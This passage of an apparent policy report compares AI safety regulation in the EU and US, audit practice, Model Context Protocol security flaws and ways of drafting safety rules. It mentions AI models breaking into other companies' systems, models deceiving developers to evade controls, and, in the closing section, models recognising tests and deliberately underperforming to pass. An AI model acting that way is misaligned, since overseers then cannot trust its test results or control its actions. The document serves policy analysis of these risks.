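For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

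OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face just before these powers took effect. Signatories had promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days of learning of them. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had instead learned of this one from a company blog post. Gao (2026) reports his complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

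The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, how they affected Europe and what the companies changed afterwards. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

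Requests for information are a modest start, and the AI Office has few people to check the answers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Code's chairs had wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. In November three campaign groups, with researchers and two members of the European Parliament, asked EU leaders for full enforcement. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

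### The harmonised standards that were not ready

High-risk AI covers a much wider range of products, from software that scores loan applicants to AI inside medical devices. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for these systems. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work.

The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It came a year before the EU adopted the Act, so the committee started work on standards for a law whose text was still changing. The standards were due by 30 April 2025.

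That left 23 months. The average European standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), so the delay was predictable. The subject was also difficult. Makers of medical devices can draw on decades of experience with physical injuries when they decide which risks are acceptable, but nobody had comparable experience of how much risk to a job applicant's fundamental rights is acceptable in recruitment software, or of how to measure that risk.

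JTC 21 missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final vote if national bodies had already approved it at the previous stage. The same month, a draft on quality management was the first of the requested standards to go out for public comment.

By then companies had less than a year before the main high-risk duties took effect, on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final date in case they never were. This would have let a late committee postpone the law, within limits. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose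 fixed dates instead:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used in sensitive areas, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Council gave its final approval in late June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), about five weeks before the first duties would have applied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that Brussels only gained time, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were mostly cosmetic. Someone who thinks the requirements are sound could still agree that the delay only gained time, since it did not make the standards any easier to write.

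The committee's working methods are now also in dispute. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations that write the standards are more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Commission has proposed changing the system for all European standards. It wants to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, make more use of specifications from other organisations, and clarify when it may issue its own "common specifications" because a standard is not ready. Even four years is longer than safety frameworks for frontier AI have existed.

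The Commission is trying something closer to the Internet engineers' method for one of the duties concerning high-risk systems. From December 2027, some organisations that use these systems will have to assess how they affect people's fundamental rights. The AI Office has drafted a template for this assessment and, Uuk reports, invited organisations to volunteer to try it before it becomes final. A trial can at least show whether people understand the questions and can answer them.

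### Why JTC 21 could not reuse ISO/IEC 42001

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. ISO and the IEC published it in December 2023, and companies can be certified against it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is a management-system standard, which governs how an organisation runs its processes to meet its own objectives. The standard requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

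These are useful habits, but they do not determine how safe the product is. Suppose two banks use AI to decide on loans. One accepts a system that wrongly rejects 2% of good applicants, and the other accepts 10%. Both could hold the certificate if each had set a target, measured the results and followed its own procedures. The AI Act addresses harm to the applicants, so JTC 21 wrote a separate quality-management standard for the Act.

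The Code has a milder form of the same weakness. It requires companies to set tiers, justify them and report to a regulator, but two companies can set different thresholds for dangerous hacking ability. The Code is more specific about security, where every company must at least protect its models against an attack by the equivalent of ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. A tester could attempt such an attack and see whether it succeeds.

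### What each route gained and lost

The Code took nine months to write, while JTC 21 has been working on the Commission's request for more than three years. The Code was probably faster partly because its drafters could start from thresholds, tests and reports in frameworks that several companies already used. But the comparison is uneven, because the Code's safety chapter covers perhaps a dozen companies that make one kind of product, while JTC 21 has to satisfy national standards bodies and write for thousands of companies in many industries. The Code's chairs could also settle disagreements themselves, whereas JTC 21 needed consensus.

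The Code's drafters accepted a weaker legal position in exchange for speed. Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance, whereas the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. But the Commission has endorsed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The drafters also relied on the companies' knowledge and let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable, the question on which their interests are most likely to differ from the public's.

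Harmonised standards could eventually offer businesses more certainty, and their slower process gives national bodies a chance to catch mistakes before the text has legal effect. So far the drawbacks are easier to see. Companies prepared for duties without knowing what would satisfy them, and job applicants and borrowers must wait 16 months longer for protections due in August 2026.

The Code may be a first stage towards a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Under the Act, providers can rely on the Code until that standard exists. Whoever writes it should have evidence that JTC 21 lacked in 2023, because the AI Office is now collecting reports on each company's models, their tests and their failures.

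## American laws and the White House Accord

The United States has no equivalent of the European Code. California and New York require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let the developers decide most of its content. In September 2026 six companies also promised President Trump that they would control their models and let outsiders audit the controls. That promise is voluntary, and the companies again decide most of the details.

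### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. As Kodama and Chen explain, it covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or have begun training one on that scale. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year have stricter duties.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need:

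`6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations`

This is more than twice the EU's threshold but only about a quarter of California's. The revenue test narrows the group further. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold but earned only $400 million would have to report serious incidents to the state, but would not have to publish a framework.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside testers and protects its model weights, among other subjects. The law leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the company, but it defines the harms more specifically, as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These include attacks with biological weapons and harm from a model that evades its developer's control, but not manipulation,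 which the European Code covers.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body published a method for testing whether a model can help with hacking, a developer could apparently satisfy this requirement by explaining why it prefers its own method. But if the developer's framework commits it to the published method, SB 53 makes that commitment enforceable. A voluntary standard could therefore gain legal force in California for each company that commits to it.

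A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company required to follow a framework. The EU's maximum for the same company is at least 15 times as high.

Under SB 53, California could now fine a large developer that missed its own testing deadline, as Anthropic did in 2024. But the developer could still extend the deadline for future tests, as Anthropic also did, if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law holds a company to its current policy but does not prevent it from adopting a weaker one. Companies that promise more also face more legal risk, which could discourage ambitious frameworks.

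Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is following its framework. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees who report violations. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report injuries or deaths from loss of control, a catastrophic risk that has materialised, a theft of model weights that leads to injury or death, or a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. A model that breaks into another company's database does not clearly qualify unless somebody is hurt or the model deceives its developer. Developers may therefore not have had to report some of the break-ins that companies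 disclosed in 2026, although these were among the most informative failures of the year.

### New York and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows SB 53. According to Kodama and Chen, it requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office put the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers. Companies that operate in both states will probably write one framework that satisfies New York.

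Congress could override both laws by passing a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so pre-emption requires either Congress or a successful lawsuit. The White House (2026) also proposed a *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which was still not law in July.

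Other federal proposals appeared in June. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) notes that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework the day after Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, at about the same time. A federal law could set the common requirements that the state laws lack. But one that blocked state rules without replacing them would turn the companies' frameworks back into voluntary promises, at least in the United States.

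The administration has so far preferred voluntary promises. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The text of the accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

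The document has one page of text and one of signatures. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it declares that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and commits each one to "four layers of controls and audits". On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates for them:

| Layer | What the company promises | Dates agreed in December |
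|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
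| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These layers resemble the four jobs in Measure 8.1 of the European Code, so the accord also borrows its structure from established risk management. But none of them specifies how much danger should stop a company from releasing a model.

The wording on hacking responds to the summer's break-ins. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that each company promised to work to prevent its models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways". Whether an intrusion breaks this promise depends on what the company intended. If an AI agent finds a password in a customer's files and uses it to finish a task, one company might treat this as a breach and another as an acceptable use of the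 agent's access.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it creates no new legal duties, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories did agree that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord could therefore become the first draft of a law, and its vague terms would then matter much more.

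### Who writes the minimum standards

The companies will apparently write the minimum standards themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the signatories had committed to "having in place minimum internal standards" by 31 January. The statement names no outside body as the standards' author, so six companies could each meet the deadline with a different text. The published commitments do not include making the standards public.

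The companies may write a common text later, since they agreed in the accord to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices as their models improve. This arrangement resembles the consortia that write most computing specifications, except that the accord reserves no place for outside researchers, customers or the public.

The government's role is less clear. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It could press the companies to agree on one text, but the December commitments do not require this.

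The deadlines also come in an awkward order. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so they may have to agree on the audit's scope and price before either knows what the auditor will check. A short delay in choosing an auditor would do less harm than hiring one under too narrow a contract. The board committee's first meeting to review compliance has the same target date as the standards, so there would be hardly any record of compliance to review. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

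### What an auditor can check

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company did not write. An AI auditor under the accord has no comparable rules and must assess whether the company's controls are working as the company intended.

Suppose two developers test their models' hacking ability in environments that should have no internet connection. The first developer's internal standard requires an outside tester to try to reach the internet from the environment before each test. The second requires only a signed statement from the contractor that the connection is off. An auditor examines 50 tests at each company and finds 50 failed attempts to connect at the first and 50 signed statements at the second. Both companies pass because each followed its own standard, even if one of the second company's environments was connected to the internet.

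If a common standard required the connection test, the second company would fail the audit on all 50. Without such a standard, the auditor can warn that a signed statement is weak evidence, but the company can reply that its policy requires nothing more. The company could also respond to a failed audit by relaxing its policy.

Checking a company against its own policy is still useful. Anthropic itself reported its missed deadline in 2024, but an auditor might find similar lapses that a company missed or chose not to disclose. The frameworks that SB 53 requires could also serve as a criterion, since they are public and legally binding. A company found to have broken its framework might also have violated California law. But two companies can have very different frameworks, so a clean report from each would not mean that they were equally safe.

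Auditors have pointed out that the accord leaves their work just as undefined. Desai (2026), who heads the assessment firm Schellman, complains in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who may conduct an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or give an auditor a task so narrow that it excludes the largest risks. Customers might then read a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

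Desai's firm sells the kind of accredited assessment that stricter rules would require, so she has a commercial interest in them, but the problem she describes is real. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from another technology auditor, adds that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them. If a thorough audit costs $2 million and a superficial one costs $200,000, and both satisfy the accord, a company has little reason to pay for the thorough one unless its customers or insurers can tell the difference.

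Draft rules on independence already exist. Eleven days before the accord, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It asks companies to use evaluators they do not own or govern and have no other significant business with. Payment should not depend on what the evaluators find, and they should keep full editorial control of their reports. The letter also asks companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.

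These conditions would make an evaluator's findings more credible, and a committee could adopt most of them now because they do not depend on unsettled science. They would not define what a model has to do to pass. An independent evaluator can report honestly that a model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks, but somebody else must decide whether 30% is too high.

Commercial practice is starting to produce common criteria for some of this work. Desai cites a joint service from the certification company AIUC and AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of how a firm protects its customers' data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The service could help a business decide which agent to buy, but that is a much narrower task than judging whether a frontier developer can contain its most dangerous models.

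Opinions differ on whether companies could fix these gaps themselves. Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency is more hopeful about self-regulation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, but only if companies work closely with the government and others. On either view, companies should not decide alone what an audit covers.

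### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

The accord's supporters immediately disagreed about what it had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

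In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law as the next step. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Under this plan, a company would no longer have the final say on whether its risks were acceptable. The government would still need criteria for blocking a training run, and the developers' frameworks do not yet provide a common set. The waiting period is easier to enforce because an inspector can check compliance by counting days, although someone would have to define "much stronger".

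Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' December article *AI leaders beg*. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by keeping out competitors. The charge is plausible in principle because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and reporting cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.04% for one with $50 billion. Desai, who favours stricter audits, also warns that smaller firms could not afford an overly expensive process.

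A law's details could reduce this problem. SB 53 already exempts smaller developers, defined by a revenue threshold, from its most expensive duties. A waiting period would also burden the companies that build the strongest models most, including Anthropic, although it might slow a challenger about to overtake them. Whether Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic from competition therefore depends on thresholds and costs that a bill would have to specify.

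Sacks's objection applies at least as well to the accord he welcomed. The companies' leaders drafted its principles, each company will set its own minimum standards, and the signatories will meet to write the later standards. Some signatories have close political ties to the administration. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed for the company, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. A company can influence a voluntary standard as easily as a law, and usually with less public scrutiny, though none of this proves that the accord's promises are insincere.

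## Where AI safety practice resembles HTML and where it does not

Early HTML is a good guide for AI standards when a mistake would stop two programs from working together, but a poor one when a mistake would let a dangerous AI model pass its tests. The AI standard most like Mosaic's image tag is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, but the two are not alike in security.

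### The Model Context Protocol

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out tasks, often with outside tools such as a calendar or a database. Without a common format, ten agents and fifty tools could need 500 different connectors. With MCP, each agent and each tool needs only one, so 60 are enough. To request a weather forecast, an agent sends a message like this:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
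 "params": {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Leeds"}}}
```

A small program called a server runs the tool and returns the forecast. If the server's programmer had written "settings" instead of MCP's "params", the request would fail at once and somebody would fix it. As with IMG, it matters more that programmers use the same word than which word they use.

With MCP, Anthropic did roughly what the Mosaic team had done. It released a working format, and other companies adopted it before any standards body had examined it. OpenAI did so in March 2025. By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, according to a count that Bucknall and colleagues cite. The Internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

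Some of the protections came later. The March 2025 version of MCP added an optional way for a server to check what an agent had permission to do. The agent's software registered itself with the server when it connected. Many server developers lacked the expertise to build this safely. Researchers tested servers that used permission checks and found a flaw in the registration step of 96.6% of them. In November 2025 MCP's maintainers switched to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work. Browser makers kept the CENTER tag for the same reason, but keeping it did not put anyone's access codes at risk.

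In April 2026 the firm OX Security reported another weakness. MCP's official software kits passed start-up commands to the operating system without checking them, so an attacker who could change an agent's settings could run other programs on the user's computer. One proposed fix would have let agents start only verified servers, but every existing server of this type would have stopped working until its author published a description in the new format. Anthropic replied that MCP relies on the settings being trustworthy, and that the developers of each application should add their own safeguards. This division of responsibility is defensible, but it means many developers must solve the same problem separately.

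Testing whether the code worked would not have exposed either flaw, since the programs connected and worked as expected. An unofficial server for the e-mail service Postmark worked properly through 15 versions before its developer added code that secretly copied users' messages to an outside address.

### Five points of comparison

The table compares early HTML with MCP and with the tests that frontier developers run for dangerous capabilities.

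| | Early HTML | MCP | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does failure show quickly? | Yes, except to people who could see the pictures | Failed connections do; security flaws may not | Often not |
| Who bears the cost? | Browser makers for broken pages; blind readers for missing text | Developers for failed connections; users for leaks | Mostly people outside the company |
| How many independent implementations? | Several browsers | Many, though a large number share the official kits | Each developer mainly tests its own models |
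| How hard is a rule to withdraw? | Very hard once pages relied on it | Harder as more servers rely on it | Easy, unless a law or contract refers to it |
| Who writes the rules? | Browser programmers, then an open IETF group, then a W3C board | Maintainers from a few companies | Mostly the developers; independent experts in Europe |

When a test wrongly clears a model, nothing fails right away to reveal the mistake. Suppose 20 released models have a dangerous ability that their tests missed, and each has a 1% chance a year of contributing to a disaster. On average, five years would pass before the first disaster, and until then the tests would appear to work. Cracks in the lap joints of boilers were also hard to see, but boilers exploded often enough for engineers to learn from the failures.

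AI safety failures also harm different people than HTML failures did. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, explain that standards for limiting harm usually need pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion, unlike standards for connecting products. A single defect could also cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, much as banks with similar holdings failed together in 2008, because most deployments rely on the same few model providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, puts the share that depends on just three providers at over 80%.

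Anyone could open the same page in two browsers and compare the results. Frontier developers mostly test different models with different tests, so a low score at one company does not confirm a low score at another. MCP has far more implementations, but the number of servers overstates how many are independent. Servers built on the official kits inherited the weakness that OX Security reported, and under Bradner's rule about separate code bases, many of them would have counted as a single implementation.

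Safety practice differs most from HTML in how easily a rule can be withdrawn. Removing the CENTER tag would have spoiled many pages, but Anthropic removed its pause commitment without breaking anybody's software. The main danger at present is therefore that a company can drop a safety rule as soon as it becomes burdensome. Safety practices could become hard to change later if laws, contracts and auditors' checklists begin to name particular tests.

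MCP is closer to HTML in this respect, and the web's record on security is discouraging. The IETF had published a method for encrypting web pages by 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default. Bucknall and colleagues credit its eventual spread to free security certificates, browser warnings, and an order that US federal websites support it. They suggest that MCP's official software development kits could similarly warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server.

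Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025, but a few companies still control MCP. The foundation's eight top-tier members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each appoint one person to its governing board, and its charter caps that tier at eight. The next tier shares a single seat, and the others have none. MCP's two lead maintainers hold their positions for life. At the IETF, by contrast, ten randomly chosen participants appoint most of the leaders, and participants can petition to remove those leaders. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that anybody has abused this control of MCP, and they acknowledge that concentrated power might make it easier to impose security improvements.

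### What should come first

People who disagree about AI safety standards often disagree about whether to start from existing practice, an agreed limit on risk, reports of what goes wrong, or more research.

Besides the developers' experience of testing, the best argument for starting from practice is that even a rough common test would make their results comparable. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, developers could release a model in the United States only if it had passed them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also want outside testing and a standards body.

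The usual objection is that nobody yet understands dangerous capabilities well enough to write them down. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* concedes that a first list of their early signs would be incomplete, but proposes that experts start with the parts they agree on. It cites SERT, a method for measuring the energy efficiency of computer servers, which an industry consortium developed and an ISO/IEC standard later incorporated. SERT is a good precedent for the order of work, but engineers can measure a computer's energy use with a meter, and there is no comparable instrument for measuring how much a model helps an attacker.

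Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the European Code, accepts the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?*. Hassabis's plan has both a voluntary and a mandatory stage, but it does not specify who would decide that the tests had proved effective, or on what evidence. Without those details, the voluntary stage could last indefinitely.

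Safety engineers tend to start from acceptable risk. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want developers to identify hazards, set an acceptable level of risk and reduce the hazards throughout a model's life. Developers would record their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulation introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. They criticise AI researchers for concentrating on whether a finished model misbehaves in tests. Ziosi and colleagues likewise recommend that developers tie each capability threshold to the severity and likelihood of harm.

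This method is appealing because it bases the requirement on a public decision about risk, not on what companies do now. Suppose a government will accept one successful attack of a certain kind every 10,000 years. If 50 people a year would attempt one, and an unprotected model would give each of them a 1% chance of success, there would be one success every two years. The safeguards would have to stop all but one in 5,000 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so stopping 99% of them would be far from enough.

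But nobody knows how many people would try or how often they would succeed. If the true figures were 5 people and 0.1%, the same 99% safeguard would be twice as good as necessary. A regulator could therefore approve or reject the same safeguard by changing two guesses, and developers would have a reason to argue for lower ones. Every decision to release a model already depends on such guesses, though, and critics can challenge them only if the company writes them down. That is a good reason to require the calculation, but it only weakly supports making the result the sole test. Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety cases into fixed standards. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company has already decided.

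A more cautious approach is to require disclosure and wait for evidence before writing detailed rules. California's SB 53 comes fairly close, since it leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. The main attraction of this approach is that later rules could respond to real failures, as the boiler code did. Trout and colleagues support the disclosure part, and want governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents, as American securities rules already do for cyber incidents. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous database for less severe incidents, like the one NASA runs for aviation.

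Rather than wait, however, they want independent bodies to write detailed standards for AI agents now and update them as incidents accumulate. Their model is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Waiting is risky because agents are improving quickly. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles about every four months, as they report, it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's incidents involved much weaker systems. Waiting for a severe incident also means accepting at least one. Defenders of waiting can reply that near misses provide evidence too, as the 2026 break-ins did. But Anthropic found its incidents only by searching its records, so anyone required to report incidents should also be required to look for them.

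Roberts and Ziosi are the clearest critics of writing formal standards for the newest problems. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, and models change several times in that period. Adding participants can slow the work further, because newcomers often reopen nearly settled questions. Some decisions also depend on local values. One interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal in Britain. Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness in language models and do not claim that their findings hold for every risk, but the speed problem also applies to tests for hacking or biological weapons.

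Having no standard also causes problems, because companies' own methods become the default and customers and auditors have no common measure for comparing them. Roberts and Ziosi would fill this gap by having formal bodies write general standards for well-understood processes, while faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, write detailed test methods. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy take a similar view in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They see no settled science of testing frontier models, so they would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. They would also have the new body state openly that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional. They acknowledge the limits of the science, but a certified process can still produce a dangerous model, as the example of ISO/IEC 42001 showed.

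### Industry influence

Developers who help write the rules may write ones they already meet. Nguyen and colleagues compare Hassabis's plan to credit ratings before 2008, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. Hassabis models his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. Kahn reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. A consulting firm that advises lawyers in securities disputes found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. FINRA's former head of enforcement has complained that some large brokerages find occasional fines cheaper than compliance.

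The problem is subtler in formal standards bodies. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies place their experts on several national committees. Each country has one vote at ISO and the IEC, so a company can influence several votes this way. One interviewee said these companies pay people to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to spare five. Influence also varies within the industry. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from the formal bodies because it had no tradition of taking part and no technical need for their standards.

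The main reply is that a committee without the developers' knowledge of how their models fail may require tests that are useless or easy to pass. The best answer would be to find that expertise outside the developers. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues for government institutes, which have technical staff of their own and can bring the other parties together. These institutes are vulnerable to politics, however. The head of the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The Trump administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

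Independent evaluators have interests too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks specifications for expert red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as the second most cost-effective of its priorities. According to its disclosure statement, three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and could profit if others follow the advice. The recommendation may still be right, and outside reviewers were asked to look for bias. But replacing developers with evaluators on a committee would not rid the committee of commercial interests.

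Nguyen and colleagues offer the most practical remedy, separating the sources of funding. Only neutral, non-industry funds would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. This would be harder to arrange than a single industry-funded body because someone has to supply the neutral money.

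The division also makes sense because developers' influence does less harm to some rules than to others. Their choice of file format for reporting test results would probably be awkward at worst, but if they choose the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, they also decide how much risk everyone else must bear.

### One rule drafted three ways

The wording of a rule can decide how well it ages. Imagine that in early 2024 a committee wanted developers to test models for hacking ability before release. It could have written a fixed procedure:

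> Before release, the developer shall give the model each of the 40 listed hacking tasks ten times. The developer shall not release a model that solves more than 16 of them at least once.

It could have specified a result and left the method to the developer:

> Before release, the developer shall show that the model would not enable a person with basic training to break into a well-defended network.

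Or it could have borrowed from the labels in the 1993 HTML draft and the expiry dates of Internet-Drafts:

> This text is provisional and expires after 12 months. The developer shall run the 40 listed tasks and publish the results, along with any evidence that the test misjudged the model. A low score is not sufficient evidence that the model is safe.

The fixed procedure would have been the easiest to audit and given comparable scores, but it would have become less reliable as models learned to recognise tests. If a model that can solve 24 of the tasks recognises half of those as tests and deliberately fails them, it solves 12 and passes. An auditor would still confirm that the developer had followed every step, and the developer could cite the standard in its defence if the model later caused harm. If correcting the procedure took as long as writing an ISO standard, the faulty version would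 have stayed in force for another 18 months or more.

The required result would not have needed correcting. But once a developer had reason to suspect that its model held back in tests, a low score would no longer have shown that the model met the requirement, and no other evidence would clearly have shown it either. A tester needs about 300 attempts without a success to establish with 95% confidence that a model succeeds in less than 1% of attempts. If the model behaves differently outside the test, even 30,000 failed attempts would not establish how often it succeeds there. The regulator would have had to block capable models or accept arguments that it could not properly check, and commercial pressure would probably have pushed it towards accepting them.

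The provisional version would have started with the same blind spot as the fixed procedure, though its warning would have stopped developers from treating a pass as proof. It would have improved at the renewals in 2025 and 2026, when the committee could have used a year of published misjudgements to add checks for test recognition or drop the 40 tasks altogether. Hassabis suggests updating tests even more often, perhaps every three months at first, which would allow six revisions in the 18 months that the fastest ISO standards take. He also wants the standards body eventually to write tests that developers cannot see in advance. This would prevent developers from training their models on the answers, but a model could still recognise that it was being tested.

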